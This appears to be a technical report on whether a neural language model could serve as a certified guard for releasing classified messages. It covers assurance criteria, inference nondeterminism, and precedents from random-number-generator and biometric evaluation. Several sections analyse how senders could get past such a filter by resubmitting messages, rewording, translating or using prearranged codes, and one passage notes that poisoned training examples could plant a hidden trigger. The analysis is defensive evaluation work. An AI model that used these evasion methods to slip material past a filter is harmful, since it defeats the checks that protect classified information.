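The ACCAT Guard also depended on KSOS, a security kernel meant to support Unix programs. The KSOS developers had hoped it would run at about half the speed of ordinary Unix on the same machine, but Landwehr reports that it fell far short. The guard therefore relied on both a slow kernel and a human reviewer, and neither was easy to replace.

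The Message Flow Modulator is the most useful case here because no person judged each message. A group at the University of Texas wrote it in Gypsy, a language designed for verification. It compared messages with a list of forbidden patterns and rejected any that matched. With Patterns for the list, the condition for releasing a message m was roughly:

- for every p in Patterns, p does not occur in m.

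The owner wants m to reveal nothing classified, which is a different condition from containing no listed pattern. Suppose the list contains a submarine's name. A proof can show that the program stops every message containing that name, but a message about "the boat that left on Tuesday" will pass. The proof would still be correct, since the message contains no listed pattern.

These cases mostly support the view that the proofs covered the mechanism but not the judgement about what to release. However, a proof can cover the whole release decision for a fixed-format report whose fields must come from an approved list, only because people made that judgement when they approved the values. They could have overlooked, for instance, that two values, each harmless alone, reveal something sensitive together.

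None of the five projects had a rule of that kind for free text, so these developers did not verify a judgement about prose. This does not prove that nobody could, and it is thin evidence for any general conclusion, because there were only five projects and none was finished when Landwehr wrote.

No one verified the human reviewers either. The ACCAT Guard was designed on the assumption that the officer would recognise sensitive material, but a tired officer can approve the wrong message. Human review is also slow, which is the practical reason for wanting a model to do it. At one minute per message, reviewing the example guard's 10,000 daily messages would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

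Lipner thinks trusted subjects weakened the case for the whole approach. In the Military Message Experiment, a Navy trial of secure electronic messages, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable. Such systems needed exceptions to be usable, but the exceptions undermined the model's soundness. This problem is especially serious for a guard, because its main job is to release information to a lower level.

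### How the United States assesses guards now

The National Security Agency (NSA) now sets requirements for guards on US classified networks through a programme called Raise the Bar. In a *lab-based security assessment*, a laboratory tests each product against these requirements. Products that pass can join a list from which agencies choose. Assessors then examine each installation, and an official decides whether to authorise it.

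The programme summarises its main design principles with the acronym RAIN:

- **Redundant**: more than one component performs each critical check, so a single failure does not release a message.
- **Always invoked**: the checks run on every message.
- **Independent implementations**: the redundant components use different code, so that one bug is less likely to defeat them all.
- **Non-bypassable**: no path leads around the checks.

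RAIN's principles "always invoked" and "non-bypassable" repeat Anderson's requirement that every access go through the reference monitor. Its principles of redundancy and independence differ from his approach, which was to build a single mechanism that people could analyse completely. A designer who follows RAIN assumes that a filter may fail and adds another to catch what it misses.

How much the second filter helps depends on whether the two miss the same messages. Suppose each filter in the example guard misses 1 in 500 non-releasable messages. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1 in 250,000, or about 0.7 messages a year, which meets the owner's limit of one. But if the second filter missed a tenth of the messages the first one missed, the guard would release about 36 a year. Filters with different code can easily miss the same messages, for example if they use the same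 list of forbidden words or if a sender has worded a message to avoid obvious signs of its content.

No public rule appears to admit or exclude machine-learning filters in US guards. The detailed Raise the Bar requirements have restricted distribution and may contain such a rule, so a developer cannot take the absence of a public ban as permission. The published Common Criteria do not settle the matter either. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, treats machine-learning components as an open problem and finds it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should specify.

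### Flaws in certified products

Products with high ratings have had serious flaws. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library from the chip maker Infineon. The library generated prime numbers for encryption keys with a pattern that let an attacker work out a private key from the public one. The affected chips had certificates at high assurance levels, and Patel notes that their evaluations had claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential. Two later attacks, TPM-Fail and Minerva, recovered signing keys from certified devices by measuring small differences in signing time.

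Some attacks needed much less skill. Patel cites a case in which researchers used a paperclip to defeat a certified device for entering bank PINs. They passed it through a small hole in the casing to reach a data line inside, and nobody had thought to test for such a simple attack.

Critics blame incentives for part of this record. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that searches too hard for flaws may lose business to one that doesn't. The effect is likely to be greatest in vulnerability analysis, because the criteria can prescribe a functional test step by step but not how to find an unknown flaw. The results therefore depend heavily on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

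Schaefer describes a related problem from the years before the Orange Book. After a team of testers had found flaws in a system and the vendor had fixed them, a new team could usually break in within a couple of weeks, often through a completely different kind of flaw. The core of IBM's VM/370 operating system was small and well structured for its time, but a joint team still took full control of it fairly quickly. Many of the flaws were not coding errors, so even code that matched the design perfectly would have had them.

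Lipner attributes the end of the Orange Book mainly to economics. The government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and commercial customers did not want controls based on classification labels. Evaluation results were also hard to predict. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF security software as an example of class C2, but evaluators gave it the lower C1 rating in 1984. Vendors wrote design documents only for evaluators, and their own engineers did not use them. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the US evaluation scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

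This is a strong case against the evaluations that most vendors went through. It is much weaker against A1, because only four of the 76 Orange Book evaluations were at that level and the attacks on commercial products are little evidence about those four. Lipner gives the Orange Book some credit for making vendors more aware of security and for encouraging features that are now common, though he thinks the negatives outweigh the positives.

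Patel, who used to evaluate products at a US laboratory, defends certification on narrower grounds. A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and does not guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities. A search for known flaws still catches many simple mistakes if the vendor provides an accurate list of components. Of the nine kinds of evaluation failure Patel identifies, seven come from decisions the product team controls. The other two are the limits of vulnerability analysis and certificates going out of date when the product or its configuration changes. His account draws partly on his experience at one laboratory and gives no failure rates, so it cannot show how often better preparation would have prevented a flaw.

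The defence also does not help much with ROCA. Ordinary functional tests did not reveal the weakness because the keys worked normally. The evaluators missed it too, even though they had far more access to the design than a buyer would and were examining a published mathematical operation with a clear definition of success.

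## Which requirements does a neural model fail, and how much of this is due to nondeterminism?

A neural model fails nearly every requirement that concerns specification, design and analysis, and nondeterminism accounts for little of this. Engineers can already make a model give the same answer to the same message every time, and the overhead would probably be acceptable in a guard. But a repeatable model still has no specification of which messages it should release, and nobody can work out from its weights which messages it will release.

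### No formal specification of a correct release

Class A1 requires a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 requires a formal specification of the functions that enforce it. A guard for free text is meant to release a message only if it reveals nothing classified to its recipients. To state this mathematically, the developer would have to define "reveals", which depends on what the recipients already know, including from earlier messages. For example, a note that the canteen expects 300 fewer people next week doesn't mention an operation, but a reader could infer from it that a unit is about to leave.

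A neural model has an exact mathematical description. Its output is f(W, m), where W is the weights, m is the message, and f is a long but fully defined series of simple calculations. But this describes the product under evaluation. An evaluator also needs a separate statement of what the output should be, because if the model served as its own specification, every release would be correct by definition.

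The developer can still specify the interface, for instance that the model receives text and returns "release" or "block", and that the guard treats any other output as "block". But the specification would lack a rule for choosing between the two answers. This is due more to the task than to the technology, since a conventional program for judging prose would also lack such a rule, as does an officer who reviews messages by hand. The failures below have more to do with the neural model itself.

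### No modules to examine and no source code to review

A1 requires a modular design that contains only what protection needs. Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, passes text through 36 blocks in series, which all do the same kinds of arithmetic with different weights (Cankaya 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). No block is designed to recognise a source's name, so an evaluator cannot examine that function alone. A general language model can also write poems and answer chemistry questions. The developer cannot delete these abilities, which a guard does not need, and the weights involved may also affect release decisions.

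EAL6 and EAL7 require a complete mapping of the implementation. For a neural model, the implementation includes both the program that runs it and the weights. The program can be fairly short. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one with about 14,000 lines for the main engine and 3,000 for the graphics processor (GPU) calculations. The total is slightly less than the 20,000 lines on which the security of Honeywell's SCOMP depended. People can review a program of this size, but they will not find a release rule in it, because the same code would run a model trained for something else.

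Whatever rule the model applies is in its weights. A person reading 8 billion weights at one a second would need about 250 years without a break and would learn very little, because a single weight has no meaning apart from the others.

The Orange Book and the Common Criteria also expect a link from the design to the implementation. A training program sets a neural model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. The examples and the training program are the nearest thing to a design, but no one can identify the weights that implement a particular example. Training therefore resembles a compiler whose output nobody can check against its input, and someone who tampers with the examples could plant a hidden trigger.

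The written release rules that a language model receives with each message look more like a specification, and people can review them. But the rules are only part of the model's input, and no analysis of the weights shows that the model's answers will follow them.

Exactly reproducible training would let an evaluator with the same examples, software and machines rerun the training and check that it produced the same weights. A match would rule out an undeclared change to the weights after training, but it would not show what the weights do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the company DeepSeek, lists this kind of reproducibility as a design goal.

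### No bounded set of cases to test

EAL6 and EAL7 require a rigorous analysis of how fully the tests cover the functional specification. Tests can easily cover a model's interface, which has one input and two permitted outputs, but this coverage means very little because almost all the behaviour depends on the content of the input. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

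A neural model is hard to test because no one can sort messages into groups that it is certain to treat alike. It may block one sentence and release another that differs by a comma. The large number of possible inputs would not be a problem by itself, since a modest number of tests is enough for the 20-letter code field once an analyst has read the code that checks it.

The Common Criteria also require tests of the product's internal parts, at the level of modules for EAL6 and of the implementation for EAL7. A tester can record the output of one of the model's blocks and confirm that the arithmetic is right. But the tester has no design document specifying what the block should contribute to a release decision, so this does not test the model's judgement.

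### What a model can still satisfy

The Department of Defense derived the Orange Book's criteria from six fundamental requirements:

- an explicit security policy;
- labels on the objects that the policy protects;
- identification of users;
- an audit record of security-relevant actions;
- mechanisms that people can evaluate independently;
- continuous protection of those mechanisms against unauthorised change.

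Conventional software around the model can handle labels, identification and the audit record. It can also ensure that every message goes through the model and that nothing else can reach the lower network. The model can run on a machine with no other connections. These measures meet Anderson's requirements that the mechanism be tamperproof and always invoked, to the extent that the surrounding software is sound.

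Continuous protection is also feasible because the weights are an ordinary file. The developer can publish a *hash*, a short value computed from the file that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does, and the guard can verify it each time it starts. The developer can also sign the file so that a customer can check where it came from. These measures would satisfy much of what A1 requires for trusted distribution.

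A hash identifies the weights but does not show whether they make good decisions. After retraining, the version-comparison tool that A1 requires could list millions or billions of changed weights, but nobody could tell from the list whether the changes were the intended ones.

The hash also has to cover more than the weights. Cankaya found that major updates to a library of GPU routines changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. The same weights can therefore give slightly different results after a software update, so an evaluator would have to treat the weights, software and type of GPU as a single configuration.

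### Where nondeterminism comes from

Nondeterminism and opacity are separate problems. People cannot explain a neural model's decisions by reading it, even if the model is deterministic and always gives the same answer to the same input. A ten-line program that draws a random number and releases one message in a hundred is nondeterministic, yet anyone can see exactly what it does. Randomness does not in itself prevent certification, since evaluators certify products with random-number generators.

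Some of the randomness is deliberate. A language model builds its answer from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. Suppose a guard's model can answer only "release" or "block", and the score for "block" is higher by g. At temperature T, the probability of release is:

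- P(release) = 1 / (1 + e^(g/T))

If g is 4.6, the probability is about 1 per cent at temperature 1 and about 1 in 10,000 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, so it always blocks the message. A classifier with a fixed threshold makes no random draw.

The owner can also keep the draw but fix its *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random values. With a fixed seed, the same message gets the same draw every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a separate seed for each request in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

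Even at temperature 0, the scores themselves can vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

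Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of additions in language models usually varies because of *batching*. A server processes several requests together, and its software divides up the additions according to the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user can get a different answer because other people are using the system. Many engineers had assumed the cause was that a GPU's processors finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result.

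Cankaya's experiments support this explanation. Results matched to the last bit when he kept the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs the same. The only true randomness came from certain routines for models with compressed weights, in which processors added their results in whatever order they finished.

In those tests, the number of other requests could affect the result, but their content never did. Content can have an effect in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of AI services, notes that the choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch. In a guard, one sender's message could then affect the decision on another sender's message, so evaluators would have one more channel to analyse.

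### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

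The company then replaced the routines for the relevant calculations with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A small rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. But each new token depends on the earlier ones, so after one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that a model produced with and without batching. The answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but very few tokens matched after the first difference. This suggests that a guard's model is more exposed to rounding differences if it writes out its reasons before deciding than if it answers with one word.

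Final answers can change too. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. The rate for release decisions could be quite different, but at 2.5 per cent, about 250 of the example guard's decisions each day would depend on server load.

### What determinism costs

Several groups have since tried to make determinism cheaper:

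- Gond and colleagues let the model generate tokens in the normal fast way, then recompute them under fixed conditions and redo any that differ. Only requests that need determinism incur the extra cost.
- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, process each prompt separately and then pad every batch to the same size, so that most of the normal fast routines give repeatable results.
- Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast routines but stop the software from choosing between them according to the batch.

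The measurements below come from different models and machines, so they show the range of costs better than they rank the methods.

| Source | Existing deterministic methods | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | – | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| LMSYS | 61.5% slowdown, from Thinking Machines Lab's figures | 34.35% average slowdown |
| Gond and colleagues | Up to 56% less output per second | Cost depends on the share of requests that need determinism |
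| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% less output per second | 15–324% more output than the existing methods |
| Xin and colleagues | 1.67–10.3 times the normal time per token | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token |

*DeepSeek-V4* also reports batch-invariant routines with "minimal performance overhead", though this is the developer's own claim.

Slower inference matters to a company that serves millions of users, but the example guard receives only 10,000 messages a day, or about one every three seconds if they all arrive within eight hours. At the speed of Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic test, one GPU could produce 10,000 short answers in seven minutes. A guard's messages may be longer and its model larger, but the owner could probably still process each message separately instead of batching them.

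A setting labelled "deterministic" is not enough evidence of determinism, however. Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another program for running models. With a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. In two of them, none of the 90 comparisons matched when the software split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes. Such mismatches do not necessarily change the final answer, and the researchers do not regard them all as bugs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for one of the modes, describes it as a beta feature and does not list Gemma among the tested models. An evaluator would have to test the exact combination of model and software that the guard uses.

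Qin and colleagues proved that their engine is deterministic, meaning that two requests with the same prompt and random seed always produce identical scores and tokens, whatever else the engine is doing. The proof for the main engine has about 65,000 lines, or four to five per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. It assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the translation between its two parts are correct. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. High-assurance evaluators look for this kind of evidence, but it concerns the program that runs the model rather than the model itself.

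### Why a deterministic model is still unspecified

Qin and colleagues state that their proof does not show that the answers are correct. An engine that always returned zeros would meet their definition. Similarly, a guard could be perfectly deterministic and still release every message.

Determinism does help an evaluation. EAL7 requires evaluators to confirm all of the developer's test results, which is difficult if the results vary. Suppose a model releases a certain non-releasable message 1 per cent of the time. A single test has a 99 per cent chance of missing the problem, and ten tests have a 90 per cent chance. With a deterministic model, one test shows what the guard will do with that exact message. Investigators can also reproduce an old decision after a suspected leak, if they have kept the same configuration.

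But the result applies only to that message in that configuration. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their method gives the same results on different hardware or software versions, so an evaluator would have to repeat the tests after an update. Determinism also does not supply the missing pieces described above: the specification, the modules, the readable source, the mapping or a way to group the test cases.

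Temperature 0 can make a bad decision worse. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of releasing a non-releasable message, temperature 0 makes release certain. A sender who finds a wording that gets through can then reuse it with confidence, but testers who find the same wording can reproduce the failure and block it.

### Resubmission

Randomness is most useful to an attacker who can send the same message repeatedly. If each try has an independent chance p of release, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

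- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries will succeed 63 per cent of the time. Those 100 tries would be only 1 per cent of the example guard's daily traffic, so a check on total volume might not detect them.

| Number of tries | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
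| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The formula applies when the software makes a fresh random draw for each try. Variation from batching helps the attacker less because it can change the decision only when the scores are nearly tied. Most blocked messages would stay blocked however often he sent them, but he might improve his chances with a borderline message by sending it at both busy and quiet times.

With temperature 0 and separate processing, an attacker gains nothing by resending an identical message. The guard can achieve much the same by *caching* its decisions, storing a hash of each blocked message and blocking any later copy without running the model. Either measure fails if the attacker adds a comma. A fixed seed has the same weakness, because the altered message has different scores and may get a different answer from the same random draw. The guard could standardise spacing and punctuation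 before hashing, but it would then need a rule for when two differently worded messages count as the same, which requires another judgement about prose.

A limit on retries does not need such a rule, because the guard can count all of a sender's blocked messages, whatever they contain. With a limit of three tries and a 1 per cent chance per try, the attacker's chance of success falls to 3 per cent. But 20 accounts with three tries each would together have a 45 per cent chance, so the limit depends on identifying senders reliably and noticing when several of them work together.

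A stricter policy would allow no automatic retries and send every blocked message to a human reviewer. The example guard would block up to 500 non-releasable messages and 95 releasable ones a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about ten hours, compared with 167 hours for all the traffic. The reviewer would also see repeated attempts by the same sender, including reworded ones that a cache would miss, but would not see messages that get through on the first try.

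## How do the Common Criteria treat random and statistical components?

Evaluators have certified random and fallible components under the Common Criteria for more than twenty years, so neither property rules out a neural model. Physical random-number generators have to be unpredictable, and biometric systems, which recognise people by features such as faces or fingerprints, occasionally accept the wrong person. Evaluators can reliably check the number a developer claims for a generator because they have a physical explanation of where its randomness comes from, and for a biometric system because they know who each test subject really is. They have no equivalent of either for a model that makes release decisions, although parts of both methods would still be useful.

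### Random-number generators under AIS 20/31

Devices need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which runs the German Common Criteria scheme, has two sets of rules for evaluating the generators that produce them. AIS 20 covers deterministic generators, which calculate a long sequence from a short random seed. AIS 31 covers physical generators, which measure something like electronic noise. AIS 20 took effect in 1999 and AIS 31 in 2001, according to Schindler's *Overview of AIS 20/31* (2023). Developers have been able to use version 3.0 of the technical reference shared by both sets of rules since September 2024, according to BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*. In November 2025 BSI was still finalising the accompanying evaluation method.

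The German rules define classes of random number generator but do not prescribe designs. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the US rules and describes the German certification process. The developer supplies a laboratory with prototypes, documents and evidence that the generator meets the requirements of its class. The laboratory writes a report, and BSI can demand more evidence before it issues a certificate.

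#### The stochastic model and the entropy claim

Examining numbers cannot establish that they are unpredictable. The digits of pi pass many statistical tests, but anyone who recognises them can predict the next digit. In the public draft of their comparison, Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2024) accept statistical tests of the output only as a sanity check. Evaluators must run a fixed set of these tests, which can refute a developer's claim but never verify it.

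The main evidence is a *stochastic model*, a mathematical description of how the noise source behaves. Ideally it specifies a family of probability distributions that includes the true one. The developer has to justify it with engineering or physical arguments, published findings and measurements. Schindler calls this model the core of every evaluation of a physical generator. The international standard ISO/IEC 20543 also requires one, according to its abstract (ISO/IEC, 2019).

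Schindler illustrates the method with a coin:

1. Coins have no memory, so the tosses are independent and each has the same probability p of landing heads.
2. Nobody knows p, but a tester can estimate it from a long run of tosses.
3. The tester puts the estimate into a formula for *entropy*, which measures unpredictability in bits.

One such formula gives the min-entropy, which depends on how often an attacker's best single guess is right. If p_max is the probability of the likelier side, the min-entropy of one toss is:

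- H = −log₂(p_max)

A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit per toss. A developer who applies for class PTG.2, the basic class of physical generator, can claim at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy for each output bit. For a coin, this means that neither side may come up more than about 50.7 per cent of the time. The developer can also claim at least 0.9998 bits of Shannon entropy, an average measure, instead or as well.

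The calculation depends heavily on step 1. Suppose a faulty device strictly alternates between 0 and 1. Half its output bits are ones, so steps 2 and 3 would give a full bit of entropy per output bit, although anyone who has seen one bit can predict all the rest. A tester could check for alternation, but not for every possible pattern. A physical argument that the source has no memory rules out all such patterns. Like reading the code that compares a 20-letter field with a list, it lets evaluators draw a general conclusion from a limited number of tests.

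#### Tests during operation

Noise sources can fail because of age, temperature or manufacturing defects, so a physical generator must also test itself. AIS 31 requires three kinds of test:

- The *start-up test* looks for total failure and severe statistical weaknesses before the generator releases any numbers.
- The *total failure test* detects a complete breakdown of the source during operation and prevents the release of numbers with little or no entropy.
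- The *online test* checks the quality of the raw numbers while the generator runs, and has to detect an unacceptable loss of entropy quickly.

BSI doesn't specify which statistical tests to use, but the developer must show that the chosen ones work. The online test has to suit the stochastic model, and the total failure test should be based on an analysis of how the source can fail. The strongest class, PTG.3, adds cryptographic processing, which provides some protection if the source fails.

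These demands are hard to meet in practice. Patel notes that the noise source is often inside a chip whose supplier will not document it, and that a small device may not be able to store enough raw output for the analysis. Evaluators often cannot make a source fail from outside, so they may have to test the product's response to failure on a version that the vendor has modified. *Certifiable Random Number Generation in Virtualized Environments According to AIS 20/31* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, explains that developers cannot use noise sources in processors at higher assurance levels because they usually have no access to the implementation.

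### What a release model could take from the generator rules

A language model's random draw of tokens would be easy to evaluate, because evaluators would know the probabilities more exactly than they do for any physical source. They could assess the generator behind the draw under AIS 20. But a release decision, unlike an unpredictable bit, has a correct value, and evaluators would learn only how often the model will release a particular message, not whether it should.

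To follow the precedent, the developer would need a stochastic model of wrong releases that explains, from how the neural model works, how often it errs across the messages it might receive. No one can currently derive such an explanation from the weights. The sender can also choose messages that are likely to cause errors. An attacker might disturb a noise source by heating it or changing its voltage, but engineers can list and monitor such physical influences much more easily than they can list ways to reword a message.

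The tests during operation are easier to adapt. At start-up, the guard could process a set of messages with known answers and halt if any answer is wrong. This would detect a damaged weights file or a fault that made the guard release everything.

An online test would be much less sensitive for a guard than for a generator. A generator's raw numbers can be compared with the stochastic model without a correct value for each number. A guard has no correct answers against which to check its live decisions, so it can only monitor indirect signs such as the number of messages it blocks. The example guard blocks about 595 messages a day, of which 500 are non-releasable and 95 are releasable. Even if each message were independent of the others, this figure would typically vary by about 24 from day to day. The owner would quickly notice if the guard started missing half the non-releasable messages.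 But one wrong release a day, which is 365 times the owner's limit, would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation.

AIS 20/31 also has a class, NTG.1, for generators that nobody can model precisely. They collect randomness from sources such as the timing of events in an ordinary computer. ICMC's *Non-Physical Random Number Generators According to AIS 20/31* (2026), another conference abstract, gives the Linux generator as an example. The developer doesn't need a stochastic model but must justify a cautious estimate of the entropy. According to the 2024 draft comparison, the generator must also wait until at least two sources, working on different principles, have each supplied 240 bits of min-entropy.

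NTG.1 is the closest of these classes to a guard with a neural model, and its use of two different kinds of source resembles the redundant filters in the NSA's RAIN principles. But the developer must still justify a lower limit on what each source contributes. For a guard, the corresponding figures would be the share of non-releasable messages that each filter stops, including messages written to deceive it, and how often the filters fail together.

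### Biometric recognition under ISO/IEC 19989

A biometric system compares a new sample, such as an image of a face, with one that it stored when the person enrolled. It calculates how similar they are and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. Developers and evaluators describe its mistakes with two rates:

- The *false-accept rate* is the share of impostors' attempts that the system accepts.
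- The *false-reject rate* is the share of the right person's attempts that it rejects.

A higher threshold reduces false accepts and increases false rejects. Raising the threshold of a classifier in a guard has much the same effect, reducing wrong releases and increasing wrongly blocked messages.

ISO/IEC 19989, a three-part standard from 2020, adapts the Common Criteria to biometric systems. The first part adds functional requirements and evaluator tasks, the second covers recognition errors, and the third covers attacks that use fakes. Protection profiles set out the requirements for particular uses, such as unlocking a phone. CCUF (2026), the Common Criteria users' forum, lists a Biometrics Security group among the technical communities that work on such profiles. Developers can claim maximum error rates in the security target, which gives evaluators a precise claim to check even though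 nobody has specified which pairs of images should match.

#### How large a test has to be

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general standard for biometric performance tests, includes a rule of thumb for sample sizes. If n independent attempts produce no errors, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To support a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, a test therefore needs 30,000 independent impostor attempts with no false accepts. A second rule, for testers who want to measure the rate and not just set an upper limit on it, calls for at least 30 errors, which would take about 300,000 attempts at the same rate.

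Testers can compare each person with everyone else, so they don't need to recruit 30,000 people to make 30,000 comparisons. A group of 246 people provides 30,135 different pairs. But these comparisons are not fully independent. One person whose face the system easily confuses with others would appear in 245 of them, so the result is less certain than it would be with 30,135 independent comparisons. Similarly, thousands of test messages based on a few dozen reports would provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated messages.

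#### Tests with fakes

The impostors in an error-rate test do not try to resemble anyone. Evaluators therefore test *presentation attacks* separately, by showing the sensor a fake such as a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone fingerprint. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for these tests, testers report an error rate for each type of fake.

For example, if a hypothetical face-recognition system rejects all of 900 photographs but accepts 50 of 100 masks, it has accepted only 5 per cent of the fakes overall. But an attacker can choose to use a mask, and would then succeed half the time.

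Evaluators of a guard could follow both practices. They could measure the miss rate on ordinary traffic to assess accidental spills, then test disguised messages separately. They would report the results for each method of disguise, such as paraphrase, translation or a prearranged code, because a guard might stop nearly every paraphrase and still release most messages that identify a place by describing what can be seen from it.

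### What the biometric precedent lacks

A biometric tester knows who enrolled and who is in front of the camera, so the tester can almost always tell whether the system made a mistake. In a test of release decisions, people have to decide which messages are non-releasable, and two competent officers may disagree. The right answer for the same message can also change when the recipients learn something new.

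Labelling errors limit how low a miss rate anyone can measure. Suppose officers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 releasable test messages as non-releasable. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds, about 1 in 1,000 of the messages labelled non-releasable will actually be releasable. When the guard releases one of these, it counts as a miss. Such errors could be about 180 times as common as the misses that the example guard's owner will tolerate. Officers could review every apparent miss, but that would not find non-releasable messages that they had mistakenly labelled releasable.

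Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a known secret in an otherwise harmless message. They then know that the message is non-releasable, as surely as a biometric tester knows who is an impostor. However, the result applies only to the kinds of secret they thought to plant, and is little evidence of how the model handles facts that are harmless alone but revealing together.

Biometric evaluations also provide less assurance than a guard would need. According to Patel, vulnerability analysis under current protection profiles consists of a search for known flaws and penetration tests at basic attack potential, well below the high attack potential set for EAL6 and EAL7. The example guard's permitted miss rate is about 18 times lower than a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. A phone can also ask for a passcode after a few failed attempts, whereas a guard's first wrong release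 may already cause damage.

### Can evaluators test a function that they cannot list?

Patel argues that machine learning does not suit the way evaluators now write and test requirements. Under a protection profile, a claim is typically a list of items such as encryption methods, protocol versions and key sizes, which the evaluator tests one at a time. A learned function has no such list, and it becomes a new version whenever its weights change. Its typical failures come from misleading inputs or from data unlike its training examples, and people discover them rather than specify them in advance. He therefore treats requirements for such components as an open problem.

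Biometric evaluation is a counterexample to part of this argument. Nobody can list all the pairs of faces that a system should match, and many current face-recognition systems are neural models, but evaluators can still check a claimed error rate by testing a sample of people. A requirement can therefore specify a rate over a population instead of listing every case. For a guard, it might read: "Of the messages that a panel of three release officers judges non-releasable, the guard releases no more than 1 in 10,000." An evaluator could test this if someone also specified where the messages come from.

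The usual method is also less complete than the contrast with machine learning suggests. Patel notes that evaluators test requirements separately and that nobody prescribes tests of how they interact. A product with 20 on/off settings has more than a million possible combinations, and testing each setting alone covers very few of them. Evaluators accept this partly because engineers usually design such settings to work independently. Evaluators have no similar reason to expect a neural model to treat two separately tested phrases the same way when they appear together.

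Patel's point about undiscovered failures is harder to answer. Biometric evaluators can test the types of fake they know about, but a new type may defeat a system that resisted all the others. A guard is more exposed to this problem because a sender can produce a new wording in seconds, whereas a fake face has to be a physical object or an image that gets past a sensor.

So I would narrow Patel's conclusion.

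Learned functions can have testable requirements, but a requirement for release decisions depends on the panel's judgement, and evaluators cannot independently confirm that the panel is right.

### Standards for machine learning

Several projects aim to extend the Common Criteria or related standards to machine learning, but none had finished a standard by early October 2026.

| Project | Purpose | Latest known status |
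|---|---|---|
| PWI 25240 | Study how the Common Criteria could apply to AI | Preliminary study, continued in March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Explain how to apply assurance requirements to AI | Registered as a new project; still at that stage in June 2026 |
| Modular AI protection profile | Set security requirements for products that use machine learning | Proposal, presented on 1 October 2026 |
| EN 18282 | Specify cybersecurity measures for AI systems under EU law | Draft, submitted for enquiry on 7 May 2026 |

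ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for the ISO/IEC text of the Common Criteria, described its AI projects in a statement to the users' forum. In April 2024 it began a study, PWI 25240, of AI-specific threats, security objectives and evaluation methods. That study has led to ISO/IEC 26160 and to ISO/IEC 25959, which concerns attack potential for image recognition. In a separate study, PWI 25543, the group is considering whether the concept of a target of evaluation needs to change for AI and cloud services. The results of this second study could affect the next revision of the Common Criteria.

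Work on ISO/IEC 26160 began on 3 February 2026, according to a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. According to ISO/IEC, the planned document will mainly contain notes on applying the existing assurance requirements to AI and notes on the work units, the individual checks that evaluators carry out. These notes could clarify, for example, whether training data counts as part of the implementation, but a neural model would still lack the minimally complex internals that EAL6 requires. The project is also considering a new class of functional requirements for AI, where a claim about error rates might fit.

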